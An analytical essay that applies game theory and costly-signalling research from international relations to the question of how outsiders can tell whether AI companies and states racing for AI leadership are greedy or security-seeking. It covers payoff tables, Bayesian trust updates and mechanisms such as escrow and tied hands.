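# Telling greedy from security-seeking AI developers by what they do

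## The two kinds of developer and why outsiders need to tell them apart

AI developers are the companies and states that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Several openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, and they are competing to get there first. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Part of the worry is that a developer that got far enough ahead might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on everyone else and keep doing so. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it far from clear that AI can deliver such a lead, but they warn that a government that merely fears a rival will gain one might still go to war to prevent it.

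A greedy developer races for a lead in AI because it wants to use that lead against others, and it would do so even if it were perfectly safe from them. A security-seeking developer (the term has nothing to do with computer security) races only because it fears what others would do with a lead, and it would be happier if all developers held back. Outsiders can observe what a developer does and says, but they cannot see which kind it is. Scholars of international relations have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with navies and missiles, and much of their answer relies on costly signals, which are actions that would set back one kind of actor more than the other.

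Suppose two companies are each training larger models as fast as they can buy chips. Both chief executives say in interviews that they would rather go slower but can't while the others keep going. The first means it, and would keep to an agreement to slow down if its rivals did. The second would sign the same agreement, then pull ahead while its rivals slowed down. An outsider would see the same purchases and interviews from both companies until they signed, and probably for a while after.

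Security-seeking and greedy developers need opposite treatment. An outsider who threatens a security-seeking developer, or responds to its spending with a faster programme, confirms the fear that made it race. That developer needs reassurance, meaning evidence that others' aims do not threaten it. The same reassurance would give a greedy developer the lead it wants. A greedy developer needs to be deterred, either by penalties or by a rival strong enough that exploiting a lead would not be worthwhile.

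### The security dilemma

Two developers can end up racing even if neither is greedy. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives a classic account of how this happens between states. The security dilemma arises because no world government enforces agreements between states, so each looks after its own safety, often in ways that make others less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built up its own fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that naval superiority would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were right that Germany meant to use its fleet against them, but that they often overlooked what their own fleet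 could do to Germany.

He also reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would follow if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and favoured building, but never mentioned the case in which neither built. The argument that the United States must reach superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly everything) before China does can also leave out the case in which neither builds it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out to address that case. Katzke and Futerman also give an AI parallel to the British navy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He meant to protect democracies, but Katzke and Futerman observe that China and Russia have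 clear reason to see this as a threat.

Sometimes the other side really is greedy. The political scientist Charles Glaser built his theory around the difficulty of knowing whether it is, and summarised the theory for general readers in GW Research (2011), a university magazine. He separates states that want only to be safe from greedy ones that want to change the status quo, and he traces some of the deepest disputes in American foreign policy to disagreement about which kind the opponent was. Cold War hawks thought the Soviet Union was greedy and wanted more arms to deter it. Doves thought it was mostly reacting to American threats and wanted policies that would calm it.

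Glaser's theory also rules out the easiest inference. Arms races are usually dangerous, but one can still be a state's best option if the alternative is more dangerous, so racing does not by itself prove greed. (He thinks leaders often get this wrong. He counts the German naval race against Britain, the Japanese one against the United States and the American multiple-warhead missile programme of the 1970s as mistakes that left each country less secure.)

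*Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) adds that many states are both greedy and insecure. On this reading, Russia invaded Ukraine both because its leaders thought Ukraine belonged to Russia and because they feared NATO expansion. Opponents of such a state may have no good option, because restraint tempts it and a military build-up frightens it. A developer like this counts as greedy under the definition above, since it would exploit a lead even when safe. But its insecurity gives it a second reason to race, which reassurance can remove.

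### The two preference orders

Game theory can express the difference compactly. A developer and its rival each choose either to hold back or to race. The numbers below are one developer's payoffs, and only their order matters for telling the two kinds apart.

A security-seeking developer:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds back** | 2 | −1 |
| **Races** | 1 | 0 |

A greedy developer:

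| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds back** | 1 | −1 |
| **Races** | 2 | 0 |

Game theorists call the first table a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but will chase rabbits if he doubts the others. The second table is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives the greedy developer a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so in a single round it always races. The tables differ only in the left-hand column, where the 1 and the 2 are swapped, so when the rival races, both kinds of developer prefer to race too.

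A security-seeker does better on average by holding back if it thinks the probability p that its rival will hold back is above one half. Holding back is worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average, while racing is worth p, so holding back is worth more when p is greater than 1/2.

That threshold depends heavily on the stakes. Jervis argues that the fear of being the only one to hold back drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve tonight goes for the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his friends. If the −1 in the first table becomes −10, as it might for a developer that expects the winner to dominate it permanently, the threshold rises from 50% to about 91%. The developer is as peaceful as before, but it will now race if it sees a 10% chance that its rival won't hold back.

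Katzke and Futerman reach a more hopeful answer. They also model the race to superintelligence as a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". Their table, if read to fit their description of the game, gives each side 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing, with 2 for a lone racer and 0 for the state it leaves behind. On those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has a better than one in nine chance of doing so. The threshold is low because they judge that mutual restraint is far better than any other outcome, and that a race, with its risks of war and of losing control of the AI, is nearly as bad as being left behind. Both judgements are open to dispute. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states put survival first, and say they do not argue for this. Their model therefore leaves out greedy states, and an outsider still has to find out whether a real rival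 is one.

### Companies as greedy or security-seeking

Glaser's theory treats a state as a single actor with one set of aims. He grants that this is inaccurate, and it fits companies even less well. Founders may have stag-hunt preferences while their investors want to win the market. Staff can leave, boards can replace a chief executive, and the person in charge when the company gains a lead may not be the one who made the promises. Jervis notes that leaders of states also cannot bind their successors, or even their own later selves.

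The definition of "greedy" also has to exclude ordinary commercial ambition, such as wanting to outsell a competitor, or it would cover every company. A developer is greedy if it uses an AI lead to coerce others or to put them permanently at its mercy. The theory does not settle cases in between, such as a company that uses its lead to shut every later entrant out of the market.

Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stress that the motives of AI companies may diverge from those of the country they are based in. Foreign governments may not draw this distinction. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military researchers, reacting to the Go-playing program AlphaGo, consistently treated the abilities of its developer, Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American power. They had some reason to, because the US government can buy what its companies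 build, and has awarded AI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A security-seeking company under a greedy government could give that government a lead to exploit.

### Motive, competence and belief about danger

A well-meaning developer may still be too incompetent to stop thieves from copying its most dangerous model. A greedy developer, meanwhile, has good reason to invest in control methods, because an AI that ignores its orders is useless for dominating others. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that fierce rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety, and that this is already visible among companies. Sloppy safety work may therefore come from greed, fear of falling behind, or incompetence.

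A developer's motives are also separate from its beliefs about how dangerous AI is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, while most did not. People with the same motives will act differently if they disagree that much about the danger. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a state that sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China will build it if the state doesn't. If the state considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. It wants only to survive, but it will look reckless or worse to anyone who puts the risk of losing control at 50%.

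Fear can also make a greedy developer look good. Suppose it expects any race, whoever runs it, to lower its payoff by 1.5 points, because AI built in haste might escape everyone's control. Racing alone is now worth 0.5 instead of 2, racing together −1.5, and holding back alone −2.5. Mutual restraint is still worth 1, so it is now the best outcome, and the greedy developer's payoffs have become those of a stag hunt. This developer will sincerely support a joint pause. If somebody then solves the control problem, the 1.5-point loss disappears and the developer's old preferences return.

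### Learning a motive from an action

In game theory, an actor's type is a hidden characteristic, which here is the developer's motive, greedy or security-seeking. A signal is any action that an observer can use to judge the type. The outcome is separating if the two types act differently, which reveals the type, and pooling if they act alike, which teaches the observer nothing. Most real actions fall somewhere in between, and observers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change their estimate of the developer's motive.

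Take an observer who gives a developer a 40% chance of being security-seeking. That probability is the observer's trust. The developer then publishes an unflattering safety test. Suppose a security-seeking developer would do this 80% of the time and a greedy one 40% of the time, since the greedy one also likes to look responsible. The likelihood ratio, 80 divided by 40, is 2. The rule says to multiply the odds by that ratio:

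prior odds 40 : 60 → new odds 80 : 60, so trust rises to about 57%

If both types published the test 80% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and trust would stay at 40%. If greedy developers never published it, seeing it published would raise trust to 100%. An observer who waits for the test and never sees it should lower their trust to about 18%, because security-seekers fail to publish 20% of the time and greedy developers 60%.

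The rise to 57% would put a security-seeking rival above the 50% threshold from the first table only if security-seekers always held back. They sometimes don't, because they have doubts of their own. If this developer, when security-seeking, would hold back four times in five, the chance of restraint is 0.57 × 0.8, or about 46%, and the rival should keep racing. Each side has to trust the other before either changes what it does, a problem central to political scientist Andrew Kydd's formal model of reassurance.

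### Who is watching, and what they would want shown

Rival labs are deciding whether to risk slowing down. A developer's own government decides whether to regulate it, buy from it or take it over, and a foreign government decides whether to negotiate, race or, at the extreme, attack. Employees decide whether to stay and whether to report what they see. Investors decide whether to invest and how much control to ask for in return, and members of the public decide what to buy and whom to vote for. They need different amounts of proof, because an engineer who trusts the wrong employer can resign later, while a state that trusts the wrong rival may face the −10 outcome.

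The fullest description of what they would all want to see comes from Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay he wrote before the US election of November 2024. By benignness he means that a system or organisation is not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should have high confidence in four things:

- The developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves take technology that could.
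- Its statements about testing for risks and reducing them are complete and accurate.
- So are its statements about how people use its technology and what limits it sets.
- It is not planning to harm others on purpose, and if that changed, outsiders would see signs early enough to act.

Brundage excludes economic harm, including the harm one country suffers when another outcompetes it. He thinks the evidence will be hard to produce. AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can be used for harmless and harmful ends, and the information needed as evidence may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. He points out that even with cars, Volkswagen managed to cheat on emissions. But he also cites nuclear arms control, where adversaries eventually let each other's inspectors into weapons facilities.

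The first three conditions are about competence and honesty, so a greedy developer with good security and truthful reports could meet them. Only the fourth is about motive, and it starts from current plans. A greedy developer may have no plan yet but be ready to use a lead when it gets one. The requirement for early warning has to cover that case, and it is the hardest part to satisfy if a lead can open up quickly.

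Brundage has since founded an organisation to work on part of this problem, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Kahn (2026) reported its founding in January 2026 in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists trust between competitors in an AI race among the things that auditing should support. By April, in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), he was making AVERI's case for auditing the organisations that build AI as well as their individual models. The organisation is at least the right place to look for evidence of motive, though auditors will find it easier to check security measures and test results than to work out what a developer's leaders would do if they won the race.

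## Testing whether an action can reveal a motive

An auditor may be able to confirm that a developer spent a billion dollars on safety research, but the amount doesn't show why the developer spent it. The spending is evidence of a security-seeking motive only if it would have been more costly for a greedy developer, who would therefore have been less likely to do it. Yoder (2026) states almost the same test in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*: a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender but need not cost an honest one anything.

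Even an enormous sacrifice doesn't show that a developer is seeking security if a greedy developer would have made it too. But a promise that requires no sacrifice to make can be good evidence if breaking it would ruin anyone who made it falsely.

### Spence's diploma

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied when education can reveal an applicant's productivity to an employer who cannot observe it before hiring. In his example, each applicant in one group produces 1 and each applicant in the other produces 2, and the employer sees only their education. Reaching education level y costs a less productive applicant y, in money and effort, and a more productive applicant y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches some level y* and 1 to everyone else.

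A less able applicant who gets the diploma ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than the 1 he would get without it whenever y* is above 1. A more able applicant ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 whenever y* is below 2. Any standard between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. If y* is 1.5, the less able would net 0.5 and don't enrol, while the more able net 1.25 and do. Nobody in this example learns anything useful at school, so the diploma sorts applicants only because the more able find it half as hard to earn.

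Making the diploma more expensive doesn't by itself make it more informative. Raising the standard from 1.2 to 1.9 makes able applicants pay more, but the employer learns no more than before. If the diploma cost both groups the same, employers couldn't use it to tell them apart, though they might still require it. Suppose half the applicants belong to each group, and employers pay graduates the average of 1.5 and everyone else 1. Everyone will then buy a diploma that costs less than 0.5, and employers who require one will learn nothing from it. A safety policy that every AI company publishes because customers expect one could be a requirement of this kind.

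Spence adds that education may stop sorting people if it has large enough benefits apart from its use as a signal, because then everyone invests heavily in it. Safety research that also makes a chatbot sell better has the same defect. He also notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. Similarly, good security can show that a developer is competent without revealing its motive.

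Applicants can't control some of the traits employers see. Spence calls these traits indices, a term he borrows from Jervis, and shows that they can matter even when they are unrelated to ability. Employers might require 1.1 units of education from able men and 1.9 from able women, though the two groups are identical. Employers would never learn from experience to change this, because each standard sorts its own group perfectly. A developer's home country is also an index. Equally peaceful Chinese and American companies could face very different demands for proof in Washington, and those demands could persist for the same reason.

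### Kydd's two-round game

A developer that holds back may be taken advantage of by a rival that didn't and fall behind, a risk that a student studying for a diploma doesn't face. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) built a theory of reassurance around this risk, and he returned to it in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020) sets out a version of Kydd's game with the same payoffs as the stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma tables in the previous section.

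Two developers each know their own type but not the other's, and each has trust t that the other is security-seeking. They play two rounds. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to hold back or race, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. The second round has the payoffs from the tables, and the first has those payoffs multiplied by a number α (alpha). If α is 0.5, the first round matters half as much as the second. For example, the first round might be a decision whether to observe a six-month limit on one kind of training run, and the second a decision whether to build superintelligence.

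Suppose everyone expects security-seekers to hold back in round one and greedy developers to race. Each developer's first move then reveals its type. Two security-seekers hold back again in round two and get 2 each. If a developer raced in round one, its rival knows it is greedy and races in round two, so the greedy developer gets 0. This outcome is stable if neither type would gain by copying the other.

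Take the greedy developer first. If its rival holds back in round one, holding back too earns it α instead of 2α. If its rival races, it gets −α instead of 0. Either way, holding back costs it α. In return it passes for a security-seeker. With probability t its rival really is one, and will hold back in round two, at which point the greedy developer races and collects 2. The bluff is therefore worth 2t on average, and a greedy developer will race at once if

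α ≥ 2t

The security-seeker's first-round cost is lower. If its rival is also a security-seeker, holding back gains it α, because it gets 2α instead of α. If its rival is greedy, holding back loses it α. Its average cost is (1 − t)α − tα, or α(1 − 2t). In return, with probability t, it will enjoy mutual restraint in round two, which is worth 2. So its reward is also 2t, and for t below one half it will risk holding back if

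α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

If t is one half or more, holding back costs a security-seeker nothing on average, and there is no upper limit.

This is Spence's condition again. Both types can win the same reward, 2t, but the greedy type has to give up α to get it, while the security-seeker gives up only α(1 − 2t). When t is 1/4, the security-seeker gives up half as much as the greedy type, like Spence's able students compared with the less able ones.

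| Trust (t) | Greedy type races at once if α is at least | Security-seeker holds back if α is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.0204 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 1 | no limit |

Some stakes separate the two types at every level of trust above zero. But the range between the two limits is 4t²/(1 − 2t) wide, so at low trust it shrinks roughly with the square of t. When trust falls from a third to a tenth, the width falls from 1.33 to 0.05. At 10% trust, the two types can bear nearly the same losses, because a security-seeker expects its rival to exploit it nine times in ten and would lose 80% as much by holding back as a greedy developer would.

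Above the window, restraint in the first round is too dangerous. With t at 0.1 and α at 0.3, both types race in both rounds, so an observer learns nothing about either developer's motive, even if both would have preferred mutual restraint.

Below the window, a greedy developer gives up little by holding back in round one. If t is at least one half, a security-seeker trusts its rival enough to hold back in round two without further evidence. A greedy developer therefore holds back in round one to hide its motive, then races in round two, when more is at stake. Since both types hold back in round one, their behavior in that round doesn't reveal their motives.

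If t is below one half, greedy developers bluff only some of the time. If they always bluffed, a restrained first round would not raise trust enough for a security-seeker to hold back in round two, so they would gain nothing by bluffing. But if they never bluffed, everyone would trust a developer that showed restraint in the first round, and a greedy developer would gain by bluffing. At t = 1/3, they can bluff at most half the time if restraint is to raise trust to the one half that a security-seeker needs. Restraint is then only weak evidence of a good motive.

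At any α and any t, it is also possible that both developers race in both rounds. If each expects the other to race whatever happens, neither gains by holding back. Yoder and Haynes follow Kydd in setting this outcome aside, because it seems unrealistic that players with enough trust in each other would settle on the worse result. That is reasonable for two companies on good terms, but less so at 10% trust. Because this outcome remains possible, stakes inside the window allow separation but don't guarantee it.

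### The offensive realists' objection

Offensive realists are international relations scholars who think states can almost never be confident of one another's intentions and must plan for the worst. Yoder and Haynes count John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato among them, and describe their objection to costly signals as a "Goldilocks problem". When states are frightened, restraint is too dangerous even for peaceful ones. When exploitation is difficult or unlikely, hostile states will also show restraint until a better opportunity comes. The realists think conditions in between are rare or nonexistent.

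Kydd replies that some stakes in between always exist. Both types lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only the greedy type gives up a gain when it passes up a chance to exploit the rival. The security-seeker is therefore always a little more willing to hold back, and the parties can shrink the first step until only security-seekers will take it. Yoder and Haynes quote his conclusion that security-seekers can come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

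He is right about the algebra, but the realists may still be right about most real cases. At 10% trust, the first step has to be worth between 20% and 25% of everything that comes later, and stakes don't often fall within such a narrow range. Spence found the same difficulty with education. If applicants can only get one unit or three, no standard works, because one unit doesn't distinguish the able applicants and three cost them more than they gain.

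An AI developer's only options might be to publish a test report, worth perhaps a hundredth of the final prize, or to hand over its best model, worth more than half of it. At 10% trust, neither would show whether the developer is greedy or security-seeking. The developer also has to know how much its rival trusts it, because the value an action must have to separate the two types depends on trust. If trust is really 13%, that value is between 0.26 and 0.35 of the prize, a range that doesn't overlap with the one at 10%.

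The argument also depends on the premise that both types lose equally. Suppose instead that holding back alone costs a developer 10 rather than 1, as in the previous section's high-stakes case. If that is true of both types, the window at t = 1/3 shrinks from 0.67–2 to about 0.095–0.105. If it is true only of the security-seeker, perhaps because it is the smaller and more exposed of the two, there is no window. The greedy developer would bluff at any α below 0.67, and the security-seeker would refuse anything above 0.105. The central result in Kydd's 2000 article carries a condition to this effect: reassurance is possible if trustworthy actors are more willing to take risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. For AI developers that is an assumption to check. (Even under the payoffs that suit the theory, Yoder and Haynes found that people playing the game for money cooperated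 much less than it predicts.)

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, give the realists a formal model of their own. In it, two countries are unsure whether military technology gives an advantage to striking first, and each gets a slightly inaccurate reading of whether it does. A country whose reading clearly favours striking first will race. A country with a slightly more peaceful reading worries that its rival's reading favours striking first, so it races as well. The same reasoning applies to each more peaceful reading in turn, until cooperation fails at every reading, even those at which both countries are certain that they both want peace. Letting the two countries talk first often doesn't help.

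The result holds only if racing is the safer bet, which in the model's simplest versions means that a country loses more by holding back alone than it gains by joining in mutual restraint. With the payoffs used here, those two amounts are equal, so the argument narrowly fails to apply, but with the −10 it applies easily. The worry is plausible for AI because nobody knows how much of an advantage a lead would give. Yoder and Haynes answer that the model allows only costless talk, and so doesn't refute Kydd's case for costly signals. The model does show that removing doubt about motives may not be enough, because two developers that trust each other's motives could still race out of doubt about the technology.

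### Four ways for a signal to be costly

In Kydd's game the signal is restraint, but developers can also signal by spending money or making pledges. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A state can tie its hands, so that it will suffer later if it goes back on its word, or it can sink costs by paying something now. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that these differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterwards, so two other combinations are possible.

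| | Same cost whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Pays later** | Installment costs | Tied hands |

Fearon and Quek mostly considered threats, where a state wants to prove that it will fight. An AI developer that wants to reassure others has to prove the opposite, and some of the mechanisms work much less well for that.

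The US government could **tie its hands** by vowing publicly to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, an example from Patell and Guest. It would lose nothing by keeping the vow, but would lose its reputation and perhaps some allies by breaking it. This makes tying hands the most attractive mechanism for an honest sender, which has no reason not to make the strongest commitment it can. Yoder reports that Fearon infers from this that a half-hearted commitment is a bad sign.

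The penalty for breaking a promise has to be larger than the gain. In the second round of Kydd's game, a greedy developer gets 2 instead of 1 by racing against a restrained rival, so it gains 1. If the penalty is 0.5, it will promise and then race anyway. If the penalty is 1.5, it will either refuse to promise or keep its promise, because breaking it would leave the developer worse off. An observer who sees it promise still doesn't know its motive, but has less need to know while the penalty holds.

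Somebody also has to be willing to impose the penalty, and Yoder doubts that voters would often punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival. He adds that such promises usually have drawbacks even for those who make them honestly. A state that commits to pacifism to calm one neighbour is less able to deal with another, and a company that slows down to reassure one competitor may fall behind the others. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states tend to avoid binding themselves because they want to stay flexible. So a refusal to make a binding promise is not strong evidence of greed.

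**Sunk costs.** If a company gives outside safety researchers a billion dollars' worth of computing time with no conditions, it can't get the money back, whatever it does next. Sunk costs can make threats credible because a state that badly wants territory will pay more to get it than a state that is bluffing. With reassurance, the incentive is reversed. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state on its way to a decisive lead has more to gain from calming its rivals than a restrained one does, because it intends to exploit them afterwards. The aggressive state should therefore be at least as willing to pay.

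Kydd's game gives a slightly more favorable result. Winning a rival's trust is worth 2t to both types, so both would accept any sunk cost below 2t and neither would accept a higher one. The types therefore still pool. A sunk cost would separate them only if a greedy developer valued trust less than a security-seeking one did, for instance because it expected to win the race whether or not anyone trusted it.

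**Installment costs.** A developer could agree to pay for a team of foreign inspectors at its data centre for the next ten years. Quek's own example is an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an installment cost. He separates installments that the sender cannot escape from those it could stop paying, and observes that the second kind may need tied hands to support it. Even inescapable installments have the weakness of sunk costs, as Patell and Guest note, because a greedy developer pays the same amount as everyone else and can still exploit its lead. If it can stop paying, it has an even better deal, since it can pay until it is ahead and then throw the inspectors out. (What the inspectors find while they are there is a different kind of evidence, and may be worth far more than the fact that the developer paid for them.)

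**Reducible costs** are those the sender pays now and can partly or fully recover later by keeping its word. One of Quek's examples is a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis. The shelters are expensive, but they make a war less damaging, so the government recoups some of the expense if it carries out its threat to fight. Patell and Guest apply the idea to restraint in AI. A state could place assets in escrow with a third party and get them back only if it honours its commitment to restraint. An honest developer would lose little beyond the use of the assets in the meantime, while a greedy one that broke its word would forfeit the whole deposit.

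Escrow has an advantage over an ordinary promise because it doesn't rely on voters getting angry or allies remembering when a developer breaks its word. But it requires a deposit larger than the gain from cheating and a third party that the developer can't pressure. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising options, though they admit that nobody has much experience using them for restraint. They also warn that a decisive lead could be worth more than any deposit.

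Most real signals combine several of these. Quek gives the example of mobilising troops, which costs money at once and also makes backing down more embarrassing. An observer should assess each part separately, because the most expensive part is often not the most informative. If a developer builds a data centre with permanent offices for inspectors, an observer can infer little about its motive from the construction bill, but may learn more from the penalty the developer would face for locking those offices.

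Quek also tested whether the four kinds of cost make a threat more believable to ordinary people. In December 2017 he told 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over territory, and varied the cost of the threat on a scale from 0 to 10. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more believable at 10 but not at 2. Reducible costs helped even at 2. This is mildly encouraging for escrow, although people may judge a promise of restraint differently from a threat.

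### A checklist for candidate signals

An observer can put these questions to anything a developer does to look trustworthy:

- **What would a greedy developer lose by doing the same thing?** If the observer can't name a specific loss, the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1 and trust should hardly move.
- **Is that loss bigger than what a greedy developer would gain by winning trust?** It may gain a great deal, since it plans to exploit whoever trusts it. A loss that looks painful today can still be a good investment.
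- **Could a security-seeking developer afford it?** If the action would leave it badly exposed to its rivals, its failure to act is weak evidence of greed.
- **Would the developer have done it anyway?** Profit, recruitment, publicity and legal requirements can all make a good action worthwhile for both types.
- **When does the cost fall, and can the developer escape it?** A penalty that depends on a board, a court or an ally is only as good as their power over the developer on the day it breaks its word.
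- **Does the cost bear on the motive in question?** Yoder warns that observers often can't tell which issue lies behind a friendly act, and that a hostile sender has reason to pass it off as bearing on something important to the observer. A company that is generous over copyright may have given no sign of what it would do with a decisive lead.

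## Allowing for power that is still growing

A developer in Kydd's game is no stronger in the second round than in the first, but many AI developers expect to grow much stronger. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, predicts that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations. A developer that expects to gain from this has a reason to behave well now, whatever its motive, because others can still stop it.

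Imperial Germany was in this position from 1890 to 1897. Haynes (2019), in *A Question of Costliness*, recounts that Kaiser Wilhelm II decided in 1890 to acquire overseas colonies and build a fleet that could challenge the Royal Navy. His government hid these ambitions until 1897 and took care to stay on good terms with Britain. Germany's conduct in 1895 would have given a British official good but misleading reasons to trust it.

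### Yoder's three barriers

Yoder compares reassurance with coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to prove that it will fight for something. He argues that reassurance is usually harder because a state whose power is growing can gain by pretending to be benign, reassuring acts often require even honest states to give up something they value, and observers may not know which aim an act serves.

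Growing power makes a state's threats more believable, since a state willing to fight today will be even more willing when it is stronger. It also makes the state's friendly behaviour less believable, because a weak state with hostile aims has to cooperate with stronger ones, which may cut short its rise if it shows those aims too early. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro likewise argue that power strengthens a state's threats and undermines its assurances.

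Yoder's main example is China. In the early 2000s it had not yet seriously challenged the American-led order. But some American observers pointed out that a China with hostile aims would have behaved the same way, because cooperation kept its economy growing and kept the United States from containing it. This made it very hard for China to prove that its aims were peaceful.

An AI company might buy its chips from one supplier, rent its data centres from a competitor and depend on a government for export licences. Any of the three could cripple it. If the company consults regulators and treats its partners fairly, observers learn little about its motive, because a greedy company would do the same until it could manage without them.

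Good behaviour does rule out the greediest developers, but those that are greedy and patient remain hard to identify. Yoder reports that models of reassurance consistently show the greediest states revealing themselves immediately, because they want the prize too much to wait, even if grabbing it provokes opposition and reduces their power later.

He also notes that a declining state has usually shown its preferences already, at the peak of its power, when others constrained it least. Observers of a rising developer can look for smaller settings where it already has that kind of power. These may include its dealings with customers who can't easily switch to another model, or with employees who want to leave and criticise it. Its conduct towards them is some evidence of how it acts when others can't constrain it, though the stakes are far lower. Cebul and colleagues conclude that powerful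 states need to cultivate a reputation for restraint, but such a reputation is less convincing if the state earned it while others could still punish it.

**Reassuring acts require sacrifices from honest senders too.** Yoder argues that signing an arms control treaty is convincing only if the treaty favours the other side, because a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself. But a peaceful state that signs a lopsided treaty leaves itself exposed. When defence is the more efficient use of money, a peaceful state gives up little by buying only defensive weapons, but many hostile states will then do the same. Similarly, an AI company might build tools to repair software and none to break into it, but if repair is the better business, a greedy company will make that choice too.

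In AI, restraint can also mean giving up something useful. Patell and Guest consider a guarantee that a country's AI systems will lack the abilities needed to dominate others. Many of those abilities also serve ordinary science, so even a government that never wanted to dominate anyone could lose a great deal by giving the guarantee. If honest developers will make only small gestures, greedy ones can easily copy them.

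Honest states may also contribute nothing because another state is already doing the work. In the late nineteenth century, Britain maintained an open trading system while the United States kept its tariffs high. British observers couldn't easily tell whether the Americans disliked the system or were content to let Britain maintain it. A small AI laboratory that contributes nothing to shared safety work may likewise be leaving that work to its larger rivals.

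**Observers may not know which aim an act serves.** Yoder lists four reasons why China might want control of the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping, and national identity. The United States has a great deal at stake in regional military power and shipping, but little in the resources or national identity. China would therefore have reason to cite national identity even if its real aim were to control shipping. Nazi Germany similarly presented its expansion in the 1930s as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans.

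*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The statement fits a company that supports such actions because it fears what China would do with a lead, because it wants a lead itself, or because it would like fewer competitors.

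A rising power can also seem greedier than it is. The United States quarrelled with Britain over several matters in the Western Hemisphere that were much more important to Americans than to the British. As American power grew, those disputes ended in America's favour, and the two countries agreed on most other issues. A young AI company that fights bitterly over chips and staff may likewise pose no danger once it has enough of both.

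States that are bargaining have less reason to hide what they care about than a greedy developer trying to reassure others. In the 1960s the United States admitted it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to stand firm over Berlin more believable. The greedy developer would gain nothing by being that frank.

### A rival that must decide before the lead arrives

Patell and Guest build the growth of power into a set of formal models. A rising state is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, and its rival has to decide beforehand whether to go to war to prevent it. The models have three stages:

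1. The rising state knows whether it is greedy or security-seeking, but its rival knows only the odds. The rising state chooses how large a signal to send, and the size of the signal is m.
2. The rival sees the signal and either attacks, which ends the game, or waits.
3. If the rival waited, the rising state now has its lead and chooses whether to exploit it.

In a war, each side loses c. A rising state that exploits its lead gains V_D if it is greedy and nothing if it is security-seeking. Either way, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c. If the rising state leaves its lead unused, both sides get 0. The table gives the payoffs, before any signalling costs, for V_D = 100, c = 10 and V_B = 100.

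| Outcome | Security-seeking state | Greedy state | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| The rising state exploits its lead | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| The rising state leaves its lead unused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

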